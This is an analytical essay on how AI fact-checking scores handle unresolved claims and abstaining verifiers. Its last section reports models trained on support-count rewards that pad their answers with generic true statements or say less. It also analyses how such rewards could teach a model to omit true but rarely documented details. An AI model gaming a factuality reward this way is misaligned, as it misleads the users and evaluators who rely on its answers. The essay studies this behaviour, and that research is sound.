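A researcher who leaves out unresolved claims in effect assumes that they are true as often as the resolved ones. The correct credit for each unresolved claim is the share of unresolved claims that are true, which the researcher can't tell from the labels. Half credit happens to be right for Rosdal, because the claim about teaching at the school is true and the claim about playing the cello is false.

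The choice of rule can reverse a ranking. *It's All Training* asked language models what they knew about 500 subjects from Wikipedia and checked each answer against the subject's article. The models included Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Alibaba's smaller Qwen3-0.6B.

| | Phi-4-mini | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 27.3% | 31.1% |
| Contradicted | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Unresolved | 64.7% | 52.6% |
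| Score with unresolved claims as errors | 29.5% | 31.6% |
| Score with unresolved claims left out | 77.4% | 65.7% |

The scores in the fourth row are averages over subjects, so they differ slightly from the supported shares. Qwen's two-point lead under one rule is within the margin of error, while Phi leads by almost 12 points under the other. Phi's claims were contradicted by Wikipedia half as often as Qwen's, but nearly two-thirds of them were neither supported nor contradicted.

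### LLMpedia's 68 and 97 percent

The largest recent test with three labels is *LLMpedia*, a collection of about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles that three language models wrote from memory. Each model started with an article on the American engineer Vannevar Bush, then kept writing articles on the subjects linked from those it had already written. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, wrote roughly a million of the articles. The subjects include people but also organisations, such as the wartime research office that Bush headed, so the results may not apply exactly to biographies.

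A second OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-nano, extracted up to ten claims from each article in the test samples and labelled them. It did this with two kinds of evidence:

- **Wikipedia:** the full article on the subject, if there was one.
- **The wider web:** up to three pages per subject, found through a search that favoured 133 hand-picked sites, such as other encyclopedias, government sites, academic publishers and news agencies. The search blocked Wikipedia.

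The program searched for evidence using only the subject's name, so that the wording of a generated article could not influence the search. But this left a true claim unresolved if its only evidence was in another subject's Wikipedia article.

The software enforced the prompt's rule that missing evidence is not a contradiction by changing "refuted" to "insufficient" whenever the verifier's explanation contained a phrase such as "does not mention". This affected 2.3 percent of the "refuted" verdicts.

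The researchers drew 1,000 of GPT-5-mini's articles at random, and 567 of the subjects had a Wikipedia article. They also drew separate samples by the number of links between a subject and the starting article.

| Links from the start | Subjects with a Wikipedia article | Supported | Contradicted | Unresolved | Precision over resolved claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 97.9% |
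| 2 | 184 of 200 | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% | 98.7% |
| 3 | 168 of 200 | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% | 98.7% |
| 4 | 134 of 200 | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% | 97.7% |
| 5 | 111 of 200 | 69.0% | 1.2% | 29.8% | 97.6% |
| 6 | 102 of 200 | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% | 96.5% |
| Random sample | 567 of 1,000 | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% | 97.1% |

The same text therefore scores 68 percent if unresolved claims count as errors and 97 percent if they don't count at all. (Dividing 68.4 by 69.6 gives 98.3 percent. The published 97.1 is lower because it is an average of each article's own precision.)

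Fewer of the subjects further from the start have a Wikipedia article, which suggests that they are generally more obscure. The share of supported claims falls from 94 to 56 percent with distance from the start, although the first figure comes from only ten articles. The share of contradicted claims never exceeds 2 percent, so nearly all of the drop in support is matched by a rise in unresolved claims. The web check gave a similar result for subjects without a Wikipedia article. Of the 433 such subjects in the random sample, 311 had usable evidence, which supported 57.6 percent of the claims, contradicted 0.6 percent and left 41.8 percent unresolved.

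### Missing sources or invented claims?

*LLMpedia* compares GPT-5-mini's 68.4 percent with the roughly 90 percent that leading models score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and concludes that the gap is "a coverage problem, not a hallucination problem". On this view, the gap exists because the model makes true claims that the sources don't contain, not because it makes more false claims about obscure subjects.

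If a model invented more about obscure subjects, it would presumably get more dates and places wrong. Many Wikipedia articles give dates and places, so contradictions should have become more common, but they didn't.

The weakness of the argument is that a source with too little information to confirm true details usually has too little to contradict invented ones. Suppose that a model writes 1,000 claims about sparsely documented people and that only 300 are true. Coverage is 0.40, and the source contradicts 2 percent of the false claims. Then

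- the verifier finds support for 0.40 × 300 = 120 claims;
- it finds contradictions for 0.02 × 700 = 14 claims;
- the other 866 claims, of which 686 are false, remain unresolved.

For text that is 70 percent false, precision over resolved claims is 120 / (120 + 14), or about 90 percent. The table shows the same calculation for more accurate text.

| True claims | Supported | Contradicted | Unresolved | Two-way score | Precision over resolved claims |
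|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 of 1,000 | 360 | 2 | 638 | 36% | 99% |
| 600 of 1,000 | 240 | 8 | 752 | 24% | 97% |
| 300 of 1,000 | 120 | 14 | 866 | 12% | 90% |

The share of true claims falls by 60 points, but precision falls by only ten. The two-way score is much too low in every row. Precision is nine points too high in the first row and much too high in the others.

In general, let $t$ be the share of claims that are true, $k$ the coverage, and $c$ the chance that the verifier finds a contradiction for a false claim. Then

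$$\text{precision over resolved claims}=\frac{tk}{tk+(1-t)c}$$

If $c$ equals $k$, this simplifies to $t$, and precision is exactly right however little the source contains. If false claims are harder to contradict than true ones are to confirm, precision is too high. The two chances are probably similar for a birth year but very different for a hobby, because an article might mention a hobby someone has but would almost never mention one they don't have.

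The share of claims that are false can therefore grow while the rate of contradictions stays steady. Suppose that 4 percent of claims are false one link from the start and Wikipedia contradicts half of them, which gives the observed 2 percent. Six links out, 25 percent could be false with Wikipedia contradicting one in 25 of those, which gives the observed 1 percent. This would require $c$ to fall much faster than coverage. That could happen if the model gets the basic dates right and invents minor details, but nothing in the data shows that it does.

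At the extreme, all the unresolved claims in the random sample could be false. About 32 percent of the claims would then be false, and Wikipedia would have contradicted 3.8 percent of those. That is unlikely, but it is consistent with the three rates.

Other results in *LLMpedia* bear on how often Wikipedia contradicts a claim that a model made up. In a test of different settings, GPT-5-mini wrote 5,000 articles per setting, probably on fairly well-known subjects because the runs were so short. When the model reasoned for longer before writing, the share of supported claims fell from 89.5 to 84.6 percent, which *LLMpedia* attributes to extra speculative detail. Contradicted claims rose from 4.5 to 8.2 percent, while unresolved claims rose only from 6.0 to 7.3 percent. Wikipedia apparently contradicts many of a model's bad guesses on subjects like these, so a value of 2 percent for $c$ would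 be far too low.

The results by distance are less favourable to the coverage explanation. The contradicted share stays flat partly because it is a share of all claims, including the growing number that Wikipedia doesn't address. Among the claims that Wikipedia either supports or contradicts, the average error rate rises from 1.3 percent two links from the start to 3.5 percent six links out. That is still low, but the model seems to make more mistakes about obscure subjects.

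The three models also differed on a sample of 1,000 subjects that all three had covered. Wikipedia supported 88.6 percent of GPT-5-mini's claims, 85.8 percent of DeepSeek-V3's and 79.1 percent of Llama-3.3-70B's. The published precision implies that roughly 10, 11 and 17 percent of their claims, respectively, were unresolved. The verifier had the same Wikipedia articles for all three, so thin articles alone can't explain why Llama had so many more unresolved claims. Llama's biographies may have included more obscure true details or more fabricated ones. Fabrication is probably part of the reason, because Wikipedia also contradicted Llama's claims about three times as often as GPT-5-mini's.

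### What happens when the verifier gets more evidence

A more direct test is to check the same claims again with better evidence and see whether the labels of the unresolved ones change. Liu and colleagues did this with about 22,600 facts from 200 answers by Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-32B. They first used web pages they had saved while checking other answers to the same questions, then a live Google search. Half of the questions came from FactBench, a set of real requests to chatbots, and half from Reddit.

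| Model and questions | Stored pages: supported / contradicted / undecided | Live search: supported / contradicted / undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, FactBench | 68% / 5% / 28% | 78% / 8% / 14% |
| Qwen, FactBench | 60% / 3% / 38% | 76% / 7% / 18% |
| Llama, Reddit | 56% / 3% / 41% | 72% / 6% / 22% |
| Qwen, Reddit | 69% / 3% / 28% | 81% / 4% / 15% |

The live search roughly halved the undecided share. Summed across the four rows, support rose by 54 points and contradictions by 11, so about five in six newly settled facts were supported. This favours the coverage explanation, because most of these facts had been undecided only for lack of evidence.

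However, about one in six of the newly settled facts were contradicted, compared with about one in twenty of those settled using the stored pages. The previously unresolved facts were therefore false more often than the resolved ones, and leaving them out had made the models look more accurate than they were. Precision over resolved claims fell in all four rows once the verifier had better evidence, although the small drop in the last row could be due to rounding.

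These are net changes in automatic verdicts, and some verdicts may have changed in other ways. The answers were not biographies, and the facts that stayed undecided after a live search may be false even more often. But the result suggests that unresolved claims include both true but undocumented claims and a disproportionate number of false ones.

### The range that the labels allow

Three-way labels can't give the exact share of true claims, but they do set limits on it. If every verdict is right and the source is accurate, all the supported claims are true, all the contradicted ones are false, and the unresolved ones could be either. The true share $t$ must then satisfy

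$$S\le t\le 1-C$$

For the random sample in *LLMpedia*, $S$ is 68.4 percent and $C$ is 1.2 percent, so between 68.4 and 98.8 percent of the claims are true. The lower limit is the two-way score, which counts none of the unresolved claims as true, and the upper limit counts all of them as true. Precision over resolved claims always lies between these limits, and here it is very close to the upper one because so few claims are contradicted.

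The width of the range is the share of claims that the evidence leaves unresolved. The range is 94 to 98 percent one link from the start and 56 to 99 percent six links out. Precision alone would suggest that the model is almost equally reliable at both distances, while the two-way score alone would suggest that it gets much worse. The wide range six links out shows that there isn't enough evidence to determine which is true.

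The same calculation gives a range of 50 to 83 percent for the sentence about Rosdal, and the true figure of 67 percent falls within it. The range is 12 to 98.6 percent for the invented text that was 30 percent true, and 17 to 100 percent for ChatGPT's false story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, where precision over resolved claims could be perfect.

Better evidence narrows the range from both ends. For Llama's answers to the Reddit questions, the stored pages gave a range of 56 to 97 percent, and the live search gave 72 to 94 percent. In all four of Liu and colleagues' comparisons, the live-search range lies inside the stored-page range, as it should if the verdicts are mostly right.

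The ranges for two models often overlap, so they can't show which model is more truthful. Phi-4-mini's range is 27 to 92 percent, and Qwen3-0.6B's is 31 to 84 percent. Even on the shared subjects in *LLMpedia*, where relatively few claims were unresolved, GPT-5-mini's range of about 89 to 99 percent overlaps with Llama's of 79 to 96 percent. A single score would rank the models in each pair, but only by assuming something about the unresolved claims.

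### How reliable is the third label?

The effects of three-way labels depend on verdicts that people and programs sometimes get wrong. Human annotators had trouble telling contradicted claims from unresolved ones in HoVer, where the claims were complicated. They had much less trouble in VeriScore, though contradictions were rare there. The evidence on how well programs make this distinction is more recent.

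*LLMpedia* tested its verifier by having a person review 99 verdicts based on Wikipedia, 33 for each label. The reviewer agreed with 88 percent of the "supported" verdicts, 82 percent of the "refuted" ones and 94 percent of the "insufficient" ones. According to *LLMpedia*, agreement was lowest for "refuted" because it is often debatable whether a text contradicts a claim or merely fails to mention it. The reviewer could see each verdict before judging it, which may have encouraged agreement.

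The published figures are also inconsistent. If the reviewer agreed with 82 percent of the 33 "refuted" verdicts, the reviewer considered at least 27 claims refuted, but *LLMpedia* reports only 24 of the 99. The figures for a second review, of 30 verdicts based on other web pages, include 93.3 percent agreement on a group of ten claims, which is impossible because agreement on ten claims must be a multiple of 10 percent.

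The disagreements cancel out only in a sample with equal numbers of each label. *LLMpedia* argues that they largely cancel because the reviewer's totals for each label were close to the verifier's, but in the real data, unresolved claims are about 25 times as common as contradicted ones. If one in 33 "insufficient" verdicts should have been "refuted", the correction would add 0.9 percentage points to the contradicted share of 1.2 percent. If the reviewer's 88 percent figure for "supported" verdicts held for the whole sample, only about 60 percent of all claims would have confirmed support, and the lower limit of the range would fall to about that level.

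The review also can't show how many contradictions the verifier missed, because the researchers chose the claims by the verifier's own verdicts. *ElementCheck* measured this with sentences that people had already labelled. Its dataset has 5,020 sentences from 380 long AI-written answers, including biographies. Of these, 4,098 are supported, 309 contradicted and 613 unresolved. The table shows how many sentences of each kind the program labelled correctly with two different OpenAI models as the verifier. (The figure for supported sentences with GPT-5.1 comes from a separate experiment in the same paper.)

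| Correct label | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 87% | 67% |
| Contradicted | 25% | 25% |
| Unresolved | 48% | 81% |

The newer model was much better at recognising unresolved sentences, worse at recognising supported ones and no better at finding contradictions. Both models missed three-quarters of the contradictions. The researchers also tried four other ways of presenting the sentences to GPT-4o-mini, and the best found 29 percent of the contradictions. Some may have been missed because the program had to search for its own evidence and didn't find the right material. Whole sentences are also harder to judge than atomic claims.

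A tool can do well with two labels and still do poorly with three. ElementCheck, VeriScore and a third tool all gave a verdict on 2,468 sentences. On these sentences, when the task was only to separate supported sentences from the rest, ElementCheck and VeriScore both had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on each label) of 74 percent. With three labels, ElementCheck scored 57 percent and VeriScore 52 percent, where guessing would score 33. In a separate comparison on biographies, VeriFact's method scored 78 percent with two labels and 60 percent with three, while ElementCheck scored 74 and 60.

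The wording of a claim can also change its label. Liu and colleagues had people repair facts that had lost part of their meaning when a program split up the text. One fact, that the price of gold could fall by 20 to 50 percent, left out the condition that people stopped buying gold jewellery. VeriFact then gave about a quarter of the repaired facts a different label, leaving fewer facts supported and more contradicted. Liu and colleagues consider this less of a problem in biographies, where sentences depend less on one another.

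Missed contradictions make the contradicted share too low. In ElementCheck's data, 6.2 percent of the sentences are contradicted, but a verifier that finds only a quarter of those would correctly label only 1.6 percent of the sentences as contradicted. The 2 percent in the invented example is also more plausible for obscure people if verifiers miss contradictions, since a source might contradict 8 percent of the false claims and the verifier might find a quarter of those. In *LLMpedia*, GPT-4.1-nano had the full Wikipedia article and may have missed fewer contradictions. But if it also found only a quarter, the real contradicted share would be nearly 5 percent instead of 1.2, and the upper limit for GPT-5-mini would be about 95 percent instead of 98.8.

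## What do verifiers that abstain change?

A verifier that abstains gives no verdict when its confidence is too low or it can't cite evidence for one. This usually makes the remaining verdicts more reliable, but in biographies most of the claims left without a verdict will probably be about sparsely documented people.

### Three reasons for having no verdict

A fact-checker might give no verdict on Rosdal's teaching job because it has read her whole article and found nothing that bears on the claim. That is a finding about the evidence, and it leaves the claim unresolved. It might instead find a page about an "A. Rosdal" who taught in Odense, but its confidence that she is the same woman might be too low for a verdict. That is an abstention, and a better verifier might be able to reach a verdict from the same page. Or the page might fail to load, which is a technical failure and gives no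 information about the claim.

*Attribute or Abstain* (Gibba, Mandara and Mohamed, 2026) tested three systems that answer questions about African companies and cite a web page for each fact. If a page could not be opened, the paper left the claim out of the system's precision and reported the share of unreachable pages separately. A claim therefore counts neither for nor against a system when the cited site blocks automated visitors.

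Their results also show how a failure can look like caution. One system left blank 89 percent of the fields that had no public answer, but it had never started research on 45 of the 66 questions about named companies. On the 21 questions it did research, it left 55 percent of such fields blank.

Some tools do not let the verifier abstain. *Agentic Framework for Political Biography Extraction* (2026) includes a prompt for a model to judge single facts about officials. The prompt mentions "unclear" as a possible judgement, but then requires a score from 1 to 5 with "no option as unsure".

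### Confidence thresholds

The simplest way to abstain is to set a confidence threshold, which researchers call selective prediction. The verifier gives each claim a verdict and a confidence $c_i$, and the program keeps the verdict only if $c_i$ is at least $\tau$. Two numbers describe the result for $n$ claims:

$$\text{share ruled on}=\frac{\text{verdicts with }c_i\ge\tau}{n}$$

$$\text{error rate}=\frac{\text{wrong verdicts with }c_i\ge\tau}{\text{verdicts with }c_i\ge\tau}$$

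Papers usually call the first number "coverage", which differs from the coverage of a knowledge source. Suppose a verifier labels 100 claims. It makes 2 errors among the 50 verdicts with a confidence of 0.9 or more, 6 among the 30 between 0.7 and 0.9, and 8 among the 20 below 0.7.

| Threshold | Claims ruled on | Wrong verdicts | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 16 | 16% |
| 0.7 | 80 | 8 | 10% |
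| 0.9 | 50 | 2 | 4% |

Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 avoids six wrong verdicts but discards 24 right ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong verdict does and what happens to claims that get no verdict.

Abstaining on low-confidence claims reduces errors only if the verifier's more confident verdicts are right more often. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) shows that, when they are, the error rate on scientific claims falls as the verifier rules on fewer of them.

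Abstaining does not always reduce errors. In *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, Yang (2026) used 95 claims to test a program that can answer "uncertain". It ruled on 89 and was right on 97.8 percent of them. A simpler program that used the same model with web search had to rule on all 95, and was right on 97.9 percent. Each program therefore made two errors, so the six abstentions did not lower the number of errors. Three of the six claims were true and three were false, which is a reason not to read "uncertain" as "probably false". The test is too small to support broader conclusions.

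An error rate also means little without the share of cases on which the verifier gave a verdict. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, tested programs that detect fabricated references in scientific papers. Their own program gave a verdict on 86 percent of the references. It caught 99 percent of the fabricated ones excluding abstentions, but 82 percent if each abstention counted as accepting the reference.

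### Accepting a verdict only when the evidence matches

Confidence is not the only possible test. The system in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* checks whether the verifier can back up its verdict. It works in four steps:

1. The program gives the verifier, a small language model, the claim and up to eight passages.
2. The verifier chooses "supported", "refuted", "conflicting evidence" or "not enough information". It also states whether each passage supports or refutes the claim, how confident it is in that judgement, and how much of the claim the evidence covers.
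3. The program applies four rules to the reply.
4. If the verdict breaks a rule, the program replaces it with "not enough information".

The rules are:

- **Matching passage:** a "supported" or "refuted" verdict needs at least one passage that the verifier itself judged the same way, with a confidence of 0.6 or more.
- **Whole claim:** a "supported" verdict needs evidence that covers everything the claim asserts.
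- **Conflict:** the verifier must choose "conflicting evidence" if its passages point in opposite directions, and only then.
- **Attribution:** if the claim contains a word such as "said", "wrote" or "declared", a second check asks whether the passages establish who made the statement, what it was and when.

The researchers compared the verdicts on 293 claims before and after applying these rules, using small sets of evidence that annotators had already selected. FEVER 2.0 is a harder version of FEVER, with claims written to mislead fact-checking programs. The breakdown of withdrawn verdicts by dataset combines several published counts.

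| | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 100 | 93 | 100 |
| Verdicts withdrawn | 4 | 2 | 18 |
| Right verdicts withdrawn | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Wrong verdicts that became right | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Wrong verdicts that stayed wrong | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Right before the rules | 80 | 69 | 71 |
| Right after the rules | 81 | 69 | 65 |

The rules made almost no difference on the two Wikipedia datasets but led to six fewer right answers on AVeriTeC. This scoring counts "not enough information" as an error whenever the dataset has a definite label, so abstaining on those claims scores no better than giving a wrong verdict.

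The rules look better when judged as selective prediction. The published counts imply that, before the rules, the verifier gave verdicts on 87 of the AVeriTeC claims and got 19 wrong, an error rate of 22 percent. Afterwards it gave verdicts on 69 and got 10 wrong, or 14 percent. Of the 18 verdicts withdrawn, 9 were wrong and 9 were right, so the rules picked out wrong verdicts better than chance would, but removed just as many right ones.

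The attribution rule caused most of the harm by withdrawing ten verdicts, seven of which were correct. It withdrew one verdict, on a claim that 35 percent of revenue "goes to states", because the program mistook "states" for a verb of speech. Biographies would often trigger this rule, since a claim that someone "wrote" a book contains one of the listed words but doesn't report a statement.

The matching-passage rule also flagged five cases in which the verifier entered "supported" even though its reasoning and its judgements of the passages showed that the claim was false. The rule could only change these verdicts to "not enough information". Taking the verdict from the passage judgements instead would have given the right label all five times.

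The label "not enough information" can come from the verifier or from a rule applied afterwards. In one set of 33 claims, this was the final label even though the verifier had complete evidence and the dataset had a definite answer. The verifier had abstained on 15 of these claims, and the rules had overridden it on the other 18. Better rules would help only with those 18. The 15 abstentions often involved an inference that the verifier did not make, such as that a science-fiction film is not a horror film.

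The effect of the rules also depends on the model. The researchers gave ten models identical evidence and applied every rule except the attribution check. The change ranged from four more right answers to fifteen fewer, and seven of the ten models got fewer right.

### Do larger models abstain more wisely?

In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, the same team (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 300 AVeriTeC claims. They mixed each claim's evidence with material about other claims and gave it to models of different sizes. A 9-billion-parameter model was right on 186 claims, and a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family on 156. The larger models abstained far more often but were no more accurate when they didn't abstain.

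Pavlíček and colleagues also tried a stricter procedure, in which two model calls propose quotations for and against a claim, a third checks the quotations, and a program computes the verdict. It abstained on almost half of the claims, yet only 77 to 81 percent of its verdicts were right. When they removed all the relevant evidence, the models and the stricter procedure still gave verdicts on 7 to 14 percent of the claims. Some of those verdicts may have been right, because a model can reproduce an answer from its training.

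A larger source can also make a verifier abstain less. On 65 Wikipedia claims labeled as unresolved, the system in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* answered "not enough information" for 49 when it had small collections of evidence, but for only 14 when it could search a complete copy of Wikipedia. Nearly all of its errors on these claims were "supported" or "refuted" verdicts. The researchers did not check whether the extra passages justified any of these verdicts, so some of the dataset's labels may be wrong. Even so, a biography checker that searches a large source works under similar conditions.

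### Undecided verdicts that models don't use

A model that is given an undecided label may not use it. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave four models 285 AVeriTeC claims with the evidence that human annotators had collected. The models could answer "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" or "not enough information". AVeriTeC labels 150 of the claims "conflicting" and 35 "not enough information". A second test used 250 claims from VitaminC-Mixed, which Xu built from pairs of Wikipedia sentences. The table shows how often each model chose "supports" or "refutes" when the dataset's label was "conflicting" or "not enough information". Some of the figures for "not enough information" were calculated from published differences.

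| Model | AVeriTeC, conflicting | AVeriTeC, not enough | VitaminC-Mixed, conflicting | VitaminC-Mixed, not enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29% | 9% | 38% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 20% | 38% | 42% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 29% | 24% | 44% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21% | 20% | 36% | 48% |

The columns on missing evidence matter most for biographies, because sources omit details of a person's life more often than they conflict about them. The figures in these columns are also the least precise, because they are based on only 35 and 50 claims.

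The models often seem to have noticed the conflict. Xu showed them the same evidence again and asked only whether it conflicted. Two models gave answers reliable enough to interpret. GPT-5.6 Terra recognised the conflict in 66 percent of the cases where it had chosen a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 62 percent.

A confidence threshold would miss many of these errors. In Xu's test of an older panel of three models, average confidence was 0.90 when the models wrongly chose a side on a conflicting claim and 0.93 when they rightly chose one on a claim with one-sided evidence. Allowing the panel to rule only when its confidence was 0.90 or above cut the error rate among its "supports" and "refutes" verdicts from 31 to 21 percent, but also reduced the share of one-sided claims it labelled correctly from 78 to 65 percent.

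Detailed instructions helped more. The rates in the table come from a prompt that defines "conflicting" at length, instructs the model not to label a mixed case "refutes", and gives three examples. When Xu cut the prompt to the four labels with a short explanation of each, the models labeled 59 to 64 percent of AVeriTeC's conflicting claims as either supported or refuted. The paper contradicts itself on whether the longer prompt also made models label claims as conflicting when they were not.

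Asking the models to list the evidence for and against a claim before judging it reduced the error for three of the four. GPT-5.6 Terra's rate fell from 29 to 18 percent, but it also called one-sided evidence conflicting in 20 percent of cases, up from 9 percent. Claude Sonnet 5's rate fell from 30 to 22 percent and gpt-oss-120b's from 48 to 39 percent, with no clear increase in false conflicts.

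These tests of wording and listing measured the effect on conflicting claims, so they don't show whether the same changes would help when a source doesn't address a claim. The labels are also uncertain. Two people who reviewed 20 of the claims for Xu chose the same label for only ten, and they never both labeled the same claim as conflicting.

### Which people are left without verdicts?

If a verifier abstains when evidence is thin, its abstentions will be concentrated among claims about sparsely documented people like Rosdal. In an invented example, it checks 100 claims about well-documented people and 100 about sparsely documented ones.

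| | Well documented | Sparsely documented | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims ruled on | 90 | 20 | 110 |
| Wrong verdicts | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Error rate | 3% | 25% | 7% |
| Claims without a verdict | 10 | 80 | 90 |

The combined error rate of 7 percent mainly reflects the results for the well-documented people, because 82 percent of the verdicts are about them. A precision score that leaves out claims without a verdict also mainly reflects this group.

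No study appears to have tested an abstaining verifier on biographies grouped by how well documented their subjects are, but research on other tasks suggests that abstaining could help some groups less than others. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found that abstaining raised average accuracy on all five of their datasets but helped some groups much less than others. One dataset, MultiNLI, asks whether one sentence follows from another, a task close to a verifier's. When the model abstained on half of the cases, accuracy rose from 65 to 75 percent in the worst-performing group and from 77 to 95 percent in the next-worst. On a dataset of photographs, accuracy in the worst-performing group fell as the model abstained more, because its most confident answers there were often wrong.

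That study grouped examples by the combination of their right answer and a misleading clue, such as a negative word in a sentence, so the results may not carry over to obscure people. But biographies contain misleading clues too. A verifier that guesses nationality from a name may be as confident without evidence as with it, and the guess would then pass a confidence threshold. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), a study of AI-assisted decisions, warns that uncertainty is often concentrated in under-represented groups and that abstaining can widen existing gaps.

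One remedy is to report, for each level of documentation, the share of claims the verifier ruled on, its error rate on those claims, and separate rates for unresolved claims, abstentions and technical failures. Gibba and colleagues' study of African companies shows that an average can hide differences in coverage. One of their simpler systems had a precision of at least 94 percent in every country, but it gave a supported answer to 78 percent of the answerable questions about named companies in Kenya and only 31 percent in Ghana. They attribute the gap to the pages the system could search, not to the countries themselves.

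Searching further can settle some claims, as live web searches did for Liu and colleagues, but it does not always improve verdicts. Metropolitansky and Larson compared rejecting a claim after one unsuccessful round of checking with rejecting it only after three in a row. For summaries of books, the longer search raised the share of rejections that were right from 44 to 76 percent, but lowered the share of unsupported claims caught from 87 to 71 percent. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, two methods of follow-up searching with the full collections changed accuracy by −2 to +3 points, about as much as running the same check twice.

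A model may also treat an unsuccessful search as evidence against a claim. When Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.1 look up references in databases, the share of genuine references that it wrongly flagged rose from 41 to 48 percent. The model tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found no match. Most searches about an obscure person also find no match. When a rule-based program checked the references first and passed only the uncertain ones to the model, the combined system wrongly flagged about 4 percent of genuine references. The researchers developed that program alongside the test, so it may do less well elsewhere.

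The remaining claims can go to human reviewers, which, as Yang points out, shifts work to them. In the invented example, they would receive 90 claims, 80 of them about sparsely documented people. Those 80 would take the longest because the easy sources did not settle them. A reviewer might find Rosdal's name in the staff register in Odense but would probably find nothing about the cello, so reviewers also need to be able to leave a claim unresolved. If their time is limited, it makes sense to start with claims that could do serious harm, such as the murder accusation against Arve Hjalmar Holmen.

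## What does the score teach a model trained on it?

A model trained to maximise support counts can raise its score by leaving out true details that sources rarely record and by adding general truths that sources nearly always confirm. Researchers have seen models add such general truths. The formulas also reward leaving out rarely recorded details, but whether models learn to do this has not been tested directly.

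### From support counts to a reward

*FLAME* (2024) has a model write several answers to each factual question and gives each a two-way score, $S/T$ ($S$ supported claims out of $T$). It pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, and training makes the model more likely to write the higher-scoring one and less likely to write the other. Suppose one draft about Rosdal contains only the three claims that Wikipedia supports, while another adds her real job at the school. The first scores 3/3 and the second 3/4, so training on this pair would make the model less likely to write the second draft, even though all four of its claims are true.

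Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, introduced FactGRPO, which uses reinforcement learning. The model writes four answers to a prompt, a program gives each a reward, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. The reward is

$$r=\frac{S}{1+T}+\lambda\log(1+S)+\mu J$$

The first term measures factuality, and the 1 in its denominator prevents division by zero when an answer contains no claims. The second term rewards detail. $J$ is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The main version sets $\lambda$ to 0 and $\mu$ to 0.1, so the factuality term, which can come close to 1, usually matters most. VeriScore supplies the counts, so a contradicted claim and an unresolved one lower the reward equally.

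Support counts can also shape what a model learns about its own knowledge. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses VeriScore to check each step of a model's reasoning and marks steps with too little support as unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrites the answer to remove or soften whatever came from those steps, and the model trains on the result. A model that correctly remembered Rosdal's teaching job would learn to treat that memory as unreliable.

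### Which claims raise the reward?

Suppose a model adds one claim to its answer, and the claim has a chance $q$ of being supported. The expected factuality term changes from $S/(1+T)$ to $(S+q)/(2+T)$. This is an increase if

$$(S+q)(1+T)>S(2+T)$$

which simplifies to

$$q>\frac{S}{1+T}$$

So a claim raises the expected term only if $q$, its chance of being supported, is higher than the current value of the term. If the verifier never accepts false claims, $q$ is the chance that the claim is true multiplied by its coverage. The table shows what happens to an answer with 10 supported claims out of 24, whose term is 10/25, or 0.40.

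| Added claim | Chance that it is true | Coverage | Chance of support | Expected new term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A detail the model is certain of | 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.396 |
| A guess about a well-documented fact | 50% | 0.95 | 0.475 | 0.403 |
| A general truth | 100% | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.422 |

The model earns a higher reward by guessing about something well documented than by including a true detail with a coverage of 0.30. With a detail bonus of $\lambda = 0.1$, a claim added to this answer would still need a 33 percent chance of support to avoid lowering the reward, compared with 40 percent without the bonus, so the true detail would still lower it.

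The threshold also rises as the answer improves. At a score of 0.20, the same detail would be worth including, but cutting weaker claims raises the score, and once the score passes 0.30, the detail should be cut too.

A model would have to learn from many examples, rather than calculate, which kinds of detail tend to lower the reward. It might learn a cruder rule instead, such as never mentioning hobbies or early jobs.

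Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, tested a stricter reward, which is 1 if every factual sentence has support and 0 if any is unsupported or contradicted. Training on this reward made two small models say less. A version of Llama-8B went from 19.4 factual sentences per answer to 8.6, and its score for covering the key points of a question fell from 0.36 to 0.16. Qwen3-4B went from 16.0 sentences to 11.7, and its coverage score fell from 0.46 to 0.33.

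These are averages over four benchmarks, two of them made up of biographies. The key points for the biographies came from Wikipedia, so the models were leaving out documented information. The test could not show whether they also left out undocumented truths, because the key points included none.

### General truths and the Diego Suarez answer

Early in their work on FactGRPO, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed correct facts about immigration law.

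They later measured the problem by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different parts of the reward. The figures are averages over six benchmarks, and the last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | n/a |
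| Factuality | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Factuality and a small detail bonus | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Factuality and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The version with the highest precision had the least popular answers. It had added general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. This is good evidence that models learn to pad their answers under such a reward, and that the relevance term helps prevent it.

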